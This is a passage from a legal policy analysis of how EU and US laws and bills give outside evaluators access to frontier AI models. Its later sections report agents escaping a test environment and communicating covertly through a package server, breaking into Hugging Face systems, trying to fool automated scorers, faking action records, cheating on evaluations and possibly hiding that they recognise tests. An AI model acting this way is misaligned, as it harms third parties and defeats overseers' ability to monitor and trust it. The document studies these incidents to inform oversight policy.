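A better argument for applying Article 92 before release is that some of a provider's duties begin then. The European Commission says providers must notify it "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models". That duty would make little sense if a company became a provider only on launch day. If the Act uses "provider" for a company that is still developing a model, a court might read Article 92 the same way. The developer would reply that the legislature can require early notice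 without also granting early access. Early notice helps the AI Office prepare for a powerful model's release, even if it cannot test the model yet.

Regulation 2026/1755 adds a power that looks designed for unreleased models. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act, and it can act before opening formal proceedings.

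This power is of limited use for testing. It can keep a model off the market, but it does not give anyone access to the model. The Commission also needs an apparent infringement, and if most duties begin only at release, a developer may have infringed very little before then, though a failure to notify might qualify. The words "made available" do not settle whether the power covers unreleased models, because in EU product law they cover every later supply of a product as well as the first. An order could therefore apply only to a model already on sale. If Article 92 does not cover unreleased models, the implementing regulation cannot add them, because it cannot extend the Act it is based on.

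OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and some legal experts doubted that the Act applied to the incident. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports the same disagreement and notes that the Act's exemption for research and testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

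The official's view would bring some unreleased models under the Act, but only after they had caused trouble, so it would not help an evaluator who wants to find the problem beforehand. It is also one official's remark to the press, and no court has ruled on the question. For now, a legislator should assume that Article 92 gives the Commission access from the day a model enters the EU market, and probably no earlier. A law meant to provide access before release would have to say so expressly and leave the Act's exclusion out of its definition of a model.

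The Commission can still learn a good deal about a model before release if the developer agrees. Developers may show it unreleased models in a compliance dialogue, and they have some reason to, since the Commission could demand the same access the day after launch.

### What the Code of Practice asks

The closest thing in EU law to outside testing before release is in the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which concerns only the most advanced models, describes model evaluations as integral "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release.

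Signatories must ensure that qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades developers on safety. The evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. Signatories must give them adequate access, and the examples go considerably beyond what the public interface offers: the model's activations, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations.

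A signatory can do without external evaluators in two situations. The first is when a comparable model has already been shown to be safe and the new model is "similarly safe". According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the comparison depends partly on benchmark results. This exception suits a small update to a well-tested model. It is riskier for a model with new abilities, because existing benchmarks may not measure them and the developer first judges whether the two models are alike.

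The second exception applies if the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. This may well happen, because few organisations can do the work. It could also happen if the signatory offers five days of testing and demands strict control over publication, and every qualified evaluator declines. The AI Office would then have to decide whether an offer on those terms was a reasonable effort.

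The AI Office is working on standards for evaluators. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, it showed experts from 19 organisations a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the aim as evaluators who have expertise in the relevant risks and are free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Strict scoring would make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly evaluator, but fewer evaluators would qualify, so a developer could more easily claim that it could not find one.

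The AI Act requires developers of very capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the voluntary code sets out external evaluation as part of how to do so. A developer that has not signed the code can try to show that it meets the duty in another way. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, slightly oversimplified this when she called external testing of these models "an obligation of the AI Act" in remarks published in Portuguese in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). After those remarks, a developer that has not signed should expect questions if it uses no outside evaluators.

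The developer still chooses the evaluator, as it does under any duty to hire one. If a developer ignored the code's requirement, the Commission could ask for an explanation under Article 91. If the answer was inadequate, the Commission could order its own evaluation under Article 92, but the model would probably be on the market by then.

### Use of the powers up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training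 data.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which may have caused confusion. Under the Act's rules on certain AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. Article 91 contains no such exception for general-purpose models, and Article 101 makes failure to answer punishable.

Virkkunen said the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers. On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments, asking how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second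 regular meeting*, the panel contributed questions, including what the companies had since changed in their safety practices.

Virkkunen described information requests as the usual first step and said an investigation was possible later, although some press reports already called this an investigation. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used Article 92 to demand access to any model, and it has announced no fine against a developer of general-purpose models. Nobody yet knows how long an access decision would take, how much a developer would contest or whether the appointed experts would get what they needed.

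The AI Office is considering the deeper access that developers began to offer voluntarily in the autumn. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop on embedded evaluations for January 2027. Its questions include whether embedded evaluators should see models that exist only inside the company, on what grounds a developer might redact a report, and whether a regulator should grade the evaluators. It also mentions cooling-off periods for individual evaluators. If the AI Office came to treat embedded evaluation as the state of the art, signatories to the code could face pressure to accept it, which could give outsiders access to unreleased models without any change to Article 92.

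## US laws and bills on outside assessment

As of early December 2026, no US law in force appears to require developers to let outsiders test a frontier model before release. The state laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Some bills in Congress would go further, but any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

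### California's three laws

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The Act does not require an outside test before release, and developers choose and pay any evaluators they use. The state's Attorney General enforces the Act and can seek civil penalties. The Act also creates a channel for reporting safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and protects whistleblowers (Governor of California, 2025). These measures can alert the state to a dangerous model, but they do not give outside evaluators a right to test it.

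An earlier version of SB 53 went further, requiring annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The requirement was delayed to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The audits would have begun in 2030, but legislators dropped them to address opponents' concerns, the committee later recorded. The audits would not necessarily have involved testing unreleased models.

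California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), private assessors with proven expertise in AI risk. Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. A company may pay an IVO at reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether an applicant's operations and management are independent of the companies it assesses.

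The statute does not, however, require anyone to engage an IVO, or to undergo an audit as a condition of developing or deploying a model. The enacted text also does not require frontier models to be tested before release, although The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) described SB 813 as a framework for such testing. The agency is to judge applicants by their ability to assess a system or model "in operation", a phrase that fits released models better than unreleased ones.

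McNerney originally offered developers a stronger reason to volunteer. Under an early version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer sued over an injury had taken reasonable care if a state-approved body had certified the model. Under the enacted version, a court can treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This gives developers less reason to hire an IVO, but it also means that a lenient certificate protects them less in court.

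The Office of Sen. McNerney presented the law as a response to a federal government "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks. BSA, a software industry group, warned that California might diverge from international standards. The Next Web noted that evaluators depend on the companies they examine. In its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI to run a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The agency will have to decide whether an evaluator that relies on such help is independent enough to be designated.

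AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, became law on the same day and regulates AI auditors more generally. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out its main provisions. The state must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. An auditor may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. An earlier draft barred auditors from working for an audited company for 12 months before and after the audit, but the final version has no fixed period. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry and refer violations to the Attorney General.

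AB 1405 places these duties on the auditor. It does not require a developer to commission an audit or give auditors access to its models. Under the definition in SB 813, a covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon probably would not meet that definition, so many evaluators may not need to register.

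At a legislative hearing on an earlier draft of the bill, reported by Citizen Portal, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses rely on. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. She warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to inconsistent or questionable audits and create distrust. SB 813 partly addresses this concern by requiring the state to develop criteria for IVOs, but registered auditors do not have to become IVOs.

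### California's November recommendations

In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both new laws and convened four outside experts to advise on further ones. The central proposal of the resulting report, published on 18 November, is that the state should set safety standards and require independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Such a law would cover the period before release, which SB 53 and SB 813 leave to agreement.

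Licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into testing procedures and assess developers continuously. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would have "sufficient access to the models" and would send unredacted findings to state regulators. The Governor's release refers to standards for all AI companies, while UA.News describes duties on major developers of advanced models. A bill would have to specify which companies are covered. It would also have to define "sufficient", since developers could otherwise argue that a week of black-box access was enough.

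The recommendations also address developers' freedom to pick a lenient assessor. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies would keep working with them. Assignment by the state would remove much of that pressure. Companies would probably still pay the auditors, because the recommendations also include a surcharge on auditor fees to fund public computing.

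State officials could also order a model shut down if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. Without recent results from good outside tests, they would have to rely on the developer's account or wait for an incident.

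Newsom said leaving regulation to the companies amounted to "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse." He asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum. The recommendations have no legal force, but legislators could begin introducing bills on 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, Newsom's elected successor, promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

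In the same week as the report, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. The suit shows that the state can already seek a remedy after harm has happened.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and the state's Attorney General enforces it. It gives outside evaluators no right to test a model, so they will still need the developer's agreement. The main weakness of both laws is that developers base their disclosures on tests they run themselves.

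Illinois' SB 315 goes further than California or New York by requiring independent audits of companies' practices every year from 2028. But developers release new models several times a year, so a company could train and launch one between audits. To prevent this, a statute would have to require some outside assessment for each release as well as every year.

### The FRONTIER Act's two assessments

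Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the most detailed federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). It would replace the state regimes with a national one under a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A developer's duties would increase with its size, measured by revenue and spending on AI.

Large developers would have to hire a third party every year to audit whether they had complied with their own published safety framework. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the findings. The auditor would get timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, but the developer could require the auditor to work on the premises and restrict note-taking and copying.

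The largest developers would also have to retain a federally licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were good enough, which an auditor checking compliance does not have to do.

An IVO would apply an unusual standard, asking whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Technical assessors such as METR or Apollo Research can measure how well a model carries out a cyberattack, but they have no obvious way to compare that danger with the value of faster drug discovery. A developer could also use an optimistic forecast of the benefits to argue for weaker safeguards.

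The developer would choose a licensed IVO. An applicant for a license would have to demonstrate "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" and submit its proposed benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary would write the detailed rules on conflicts of interest. Strict rules could exclude evaluators with existing contracts with Anthropic or OpenAI, much as the EU's look-back might. An IVO could subcontract part of the work to a specialist, who would have to meet the same conflict rules.

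The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. The IVO duty would begin for the largest developers one year after the first IVO with capacity to take them on was licensed, and would never begin if no IVO qualified. If the rules took the full 180 days and a license followed at once, the duty would begin about 18 months after enactment.

### Testing, documents and release

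A developer would have to give its IVO timely access, on request, to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information the IVO reasonably needed. "Systems" is broad enough to include an unreleased model. The bill also covers risks from models that a developer uses only internally, so an IVO could examine those models too.

The bill does not require the IVO to test anything, however. It defines an assessment as a review of the developer's framework, practices and safeguards. An IVO could run its own dangerous-capability tests if it considered them reasonably necessary, or it could read the developer's results and interview the people who produced them. The Under Secretary could make direct testing a minimum requirement for assessments, but guaranteeing it would mean writing it into the statute.

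The bill would not require an assessment to be finished before a model is released. The IVO would set its own schedule and report at least every six months. A developer could finish and release a model a month after one report, and the IVO might not cover it until the next, five months later. The developer would have to publish a transparency report by the day of release and, as under SB 53, disclose in it how far a third party took part in assessing the model.

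The Under Secretary could sometimes get an assessment sooner by ordering an extra one to monitor "significant changes in risk", and a powerful new model might well count as such a change. This is close to a power to have an outsider examine a model before release. But the Under Secretary would have to know that the model existed, and the developer could release it while the IVO was still assessing it.

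### What follows an assessment

The IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This improves on most voluntary agreements, in which the developer sees a draft first. The public would get a redacted copy within 30 days, but the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General could see the full report and its supporting material. The report would also have to describe any significant limit on the IVO's access, so a developer could not easily hide that it had withheld a model.

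If the IVO recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do in response, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether this was adequate. The bill does not expressly require the developer to accept the recommendations, although the Under Secretary's rules might make some corrective action mandatory. A developer could therefore explain why it disagreed and proceed with an unfavorable opinion on file.

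An IVO that later found its conclusions were out of date would have seven days to file a supplemental report. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

An IVO that was refused access could not sue the developer under the bill. It could refer the refusal to the US Attorney General and to state attorneys general who had signed up to receive such referrals, and they could seek penalties or an injunction. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Companies in the top tier have had more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, or about $4.6 million a day, so the daily penalty for one continuing refusal would be at most 22% of their average daily revenue. The injunction is probably the stronger threat, because a company that disobeyed one would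 be in contempt of court.

The penalty clause covers a developer that shuts out its IVO, but it does not list the separate duty to show unredacted reports to the federal government. The Attorney General could still get an injunction, but the clause would not support a fine for withholding those reports.

The bill also gives IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits. If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Small non-profits might not take the work without such protection, but it would also leave careless assessors with little to fear from victims' lawsuits.

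The main check on careless IVOs would be the threat of losing their license. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if a model it had verified fell short, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give IVOs a strong reason to report their doubts, though they might report so many minor ones that readers miss the serious warnings.

### Emergency orders

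The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. After a preliminary determination, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer could request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order with adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Violations could cost up to $10 million per day, and anyone who willfully violated an order could face up to ten years in prison.

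These orders could stop a release, but they do not guarantee that anyone tests the model first. The Secretary would need evidence of danger to act, and the bill provides no direct power to demand a model and examine it. Most of the evidence would have to come from the IVO, the developer's own reports or a voluntary arrangement such as CAISI's. If no IVO had examined an unreleased model, the Secretary might have very little evidence about it.

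The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would gain a known procedure and a right to judicial review. But if the procedure proved too slow or the definition of risk too narrow, the government could not use another power for that purpose.

### What would happen to state law

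The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosures about catastrophic risk, third-party assessment or incident reporting. Third-party assessment expressly includes requirements to provide access to a model, its weights or its source code for an assessment. If Congress enacted this language, states could no longer pass laws that give evaluators a right to test frontier models for catastrophic risks or that require the independent testing California's report recommends.

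The clause's effect on existing state laws is less certain. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* states that the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, RAISE and Illinois' SB 315. But the clause bars states from enforcing requirements that impose "new" obligations, without defining "new". A state could argue that duties already in force when Congress acted were not new. A developer would respond that the word "enforce" would have little effect if the clause covered only future laws. Congress could avoid a lawsuit over this by naming the state statutes covered or giving a cut-off date.

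States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, regulate businesses that use AI, and set conditions on what their own agencies buy. A state could try to require outside testing of any model it buys. A developer could avoid that requirement by giving up the contract, but a large state is a valuable customer. California's proposed shutdown power might also survive, because emergency orders are not among the three areas and the federal bill's limits on such orders apply to federal officials.

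The summary justifies preemption on the grounds that it would cover the functions the federal law takes over. Developers would then have one set of rules to follow, which is easier than following several that overlap. The objection is that Congress would remove the states' power to require access while creating only a limited federal duty. Newsom has asked Congress to do the opposite and treat California's framework as "a floor, not a ceiling." For a legislator who wants to require testing before release, whether to preempt the states may be the most important choice in the bill, because a weak federal law that preempts them could leave less room for access than no federal law.

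As of early December 2026 the FRONTIER Act had not become law. None of its duties applied, and it preempted nothing.

### Testing by the federal government

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, took a much more direct approach in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and weights on request. A company that did not comply could not deploy its system. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, which is the maximum under the FRONTIER Act for refusing an IVO access.

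Under this bill, the government would test the model itself rather than rely mainly on the developer's documents. The department would choose the methods and could bring in independent third parties, who would work within the government's program. The developer could not exclude these evaluators by rejecting their contract terms. Developers would have to participate to deploy a model, but the bill sets no minimum score.

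The bill's sponsors wanted Congress and the public to have better information about the risks of advanced AI. The Department of Energy is a plausible choice for the work because its national laboratories have powerful computers and long experience with nuclear secrets. The obvious objection is that handing over a model's weights creates another copy to steal, and a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Testing at the developer's facilities would avoid some of this risk but leave the developer in control of the equipment. The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

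Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has also proposed government review. As under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the government would conduct the review, so private evaluators would depend on officials to involve them. Any such plan has to give officials a way to obtain the model, because a review based on what a developer chooses to submit would differ little from CAISI's current agreements.

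Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which combines registered evaluators with a 72-hour deadline for reports. Only a federal judge could block a model. This would protect developers from officials acting on political grounds, a real concern when one administration can be friendly to a company and the next hostile. But a judge would have to decide a highly technical question within days, probably on evidence that came largely from the developer. Anthropic is also one of the companies the law would regulate. It knows better than most what evaluators need, but it has an interest in terms it can already meet.

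Australia has also proposed mandatory evaluations, but these would give outsiders access only if the law required developers to admit a government tester or an independent body. The law could instead require developers to test their own models and report the results. Australia would also face a problem that California does not, because the leading developers are based abroad and could delay release in Australia if they objected to the terms.

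### The measures by legal form

None of these laws and bills gives an outside evaluator its own right to enter a developer's premises or test its model. The table classifies each one by the form it most resembles.

| Measure | Legal form | Outside assessment | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Voluntary access agreement | The developer discloses any outside involvement | In force |
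| California SB 813 | Voluntary access agreement | The state designates IVOs; developers need not use them | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027, criteria due by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Voluntary access agreement | Auditors must register; developers need not hire them | Signed; registry due by 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Voluntary access agreement | None required | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
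| Illinois SB 315 | Duty to hire an evaluator | Annual independent audit | State law; audits begin in 2028 |
| California's recommendations | Duty to hire an evaluator; closer to a regulator's power if the state assigns the work | Independent testing at every stage, including before release | Not binding; legislation expected in 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Duty to hire an evaluator, with some powers for the regulator | Annual audit, plus an IVO report at least every six months for the largest developers | Not enacted |
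| Anthropic's draft bill | Closest to a duty to hire an evaluator | Registered evaluators; only a federal judge can block a model | Draft |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Regulator's power | Department of Energy program, with participation a condition of deployment | Not enacted |
| Gottheimer's plan | Regulator's power | Government review | Proposal |
| Australia's proposal | Depends on who carries out the evaluation | Mandatory evaluations | Proposal |

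## Deciding whether compulsion is warranted

Anthropic and OpenAI already give some outside evaluators access to their models, so a statute that only repeated their current practice would add little. To justify compelling access, a legislator needs reasons to think that developers would otherwise test too little, test on terms that weaken the results, or not test at all. The available reasons vary in strength, and several support government testing as much as private testing.

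### Harm to people outside the contract

Hugging Face suffered the break-in but had no say in how OpenAI tested its models. Brundage and colleagues point out that people outside the developers bear the risks of frontier AI but have little ability to examine or contest them. A developer deciding how much outside testing to arrange will count all of its own possible losses, but will count other people's losses only to the extent that it expects to pay for them.

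Suppose a thorough outside test would cost a developer $5 million, mostly through delay, and would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. The test is worth $10 million to everyone the accident might hurt. If the developer expects to pay a fifth of the damage, the test is worth only $2 million to the developer, so the developer will skip it.

One answer is to make the developer liable for all the damage. The developer would then value the test at $10 million and pay for it, and no official would have to decide what a good test looks like. This works best when a court can trace the harm and the company can pay for it. A large developer could probably compensate the victim of a break-in, but liability works badly for an engineered pandemic, which could cost more than any company owns. Liability can also discourage testing, because a written finding that a model is dangerous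 would help a future plaintiff.

Insurance might fill part of the gap, since an insurer could demand an outside test before covering a developer. But insurers are still asking governments whether they may exclude AI risks, according to Brundage and colleagues, who want governments to decide quickly.

### Control over what evaluators ask and publish

A developer that can withdraw access has influence over an evaluator even if it never uses that power. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, and that the company could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said it had not changed any conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

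Anthropic had even broader rights over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It could have vetoed the whole review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. In November METR published another review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time with the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

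These reviews are good evidence that an invited evaluator can disagree in public, but they can't show which questions an evaluator decided not to ask. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free computing give it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers. A separate METR study, covered in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, drew on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates, which were of interest to investors because the company was preparing to go public at the time.

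Requiring outside testing by law would reduce a developer's influence over its evaluator only if the law also limited the developer's power to choose the evaluator, set the questions and redact the report. If the law only required developers to hire an evaluator, METR would still depend on them to invite it back.

### Developers that would not volunteer

A developer that suspects its safeguards are weak has the most to lose from letting outside evaluators test its models. If access is voluntary, evaluators may therefore learn the most about the developers that need the least oversight.

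The incidents of 2026 complicate this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic have made the most detailed commitments to embedded evaluators, yet agents from both companies broke into other organizations' systems, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts. A developer's openness may be a poor guide to its safety, or open developers may disclose incidents that others would keep quiet. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without access to the other developers.

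Defenders of the voluntary system can argue that if customers treated a refusal as a bad sign, most developers would allow testing to avoid suspicion. But this would work only if customers could tell a thorough test from a shallow one. Otherwise, a reluctant developer could agree to four days of testing and advertise the result. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that "transparency is quite poor overall right now."

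A more serious objection is that a law can force a reluctant developer to comply without making it helpful. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI raised the limit on their AI analysis from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of text) per minute. It also switched off filters that had been hindering their work, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Under a statute that required only "relevant transcripts", OpenAI could have complied by handing over the transcripts, without giving any of this help.

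Generous developers might also cut back to the legal minimum. Even Brundage and colleagues, who favor auditing, worry that it could turn into a "checkbox exercise". Compulsion therefore produces more information overall only if it makes reluctant developers reveal more than it leads generous ones to withhold. There is no good evidence yet on either amount.

### The cost of waiting alone

A developer that waits 20 business days for a test gives its competitors about a month, which matters more the faster models improve. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown while METR was still collecting its data. This fits the argument that even a willing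 developer finds it hard to slow down alone, though one company's experience is weak evidence.

A common duty would impose the same wait on every developer it covered, which may help explain why Anthropic drafted a bill that would make outside reviews compulsory. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the policy framework behind the bill. To be covered, a developer must train a very large model and also pass one of two size tests: annual AI revenue above $500 million, or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. Smaller competitors could still avoid the wait, as could foreign developers that stayed out of the US market, so the strength of the competition argument depends on which developers the law covers.

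Governments can sometimes get a developer to delay a broad release without a statute. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners because the US government asked it to. But that was one launch by one developer, and a competitor that ignored a similar request would gain the time OpenAI gave up.

### Comparable results from imperfect tests

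Evaluators can also reach very different results from the same data. METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
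|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A law restricting models with a horizon above 40 hours would not have applied to Sol under METR's standard method, but would have applied under either of the others. Requiring a single method would stop evaluators from choosing the one that suits them, but it would not make the result accurate, and METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. A legislature could more usefully standardize test conditions, such as the minimum time, the model version and what the evaluator must disclose.

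Test results may also transfer poorly to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to know whether the results are informative outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that moving from one model to a system of many agents adds sources of variation. The Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents working together, and testing one agent alone would probably not have predicted it.

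Models can also recognise tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports Apollo Research's finding that Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to write that it was being tested. Sol might have noticed fewer tests, or noticed them without writing this down. METR saw Sol reason about its test environment, so the second explanation is hard to dismiss. METR also said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

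A test that finds a dangerous ability is therefore much better evidence than a test that finds none. A law could sensibly attach consequences to a dangerous finding, but treating a clean result as clearance would be risky, especially if a certificate then protected the developer in court. The tests' weakness is a good reason not to set a legal pass mark, but evaluators still need access because they can hardly improve their tests without trying them on the most capable models. Stosz already considers evaluation results among the best available evidence about the safety of these models.

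### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the warning signs began in May 2026, when agents in training started leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. By 26 May they had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time.

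On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Responders traced the activity to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, added protections and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day agents found a new way to communicate.

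Between 10 and 13 July, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production server workers and download four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

Outsiders depended on the two companies for almost everything they learned.

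| Date in 2026 | What outsiders could see | Who allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 26 June | METR tested Sol through an API, including a version with guardrails removed; it read Sol's raw reasoning and heard about some internal incidents | OpenAI, under a confidentiality agreement |
| 16 July | The public learned of the break-in | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The public learned that OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI |
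| 29 July to 16 August | METR and Redwood spent six days on site with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI |
| 26 August | The public could read the outside investigators' findings, with no more than 30 verbatim excerpts of model reasoning | OpenAI, which could redact non-public information |

The outside investigation changed the explanation of the attack. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. After reading the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to cheat. The investigators also estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' actions, although the fakes they found were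 small experiments and easy to spot.

The investigators had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, and they had no direct access to the company's infrastructure. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes, how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A regulator would probably want to know most of what was excluded, and a statutory power to investigate incidents could have covered it.

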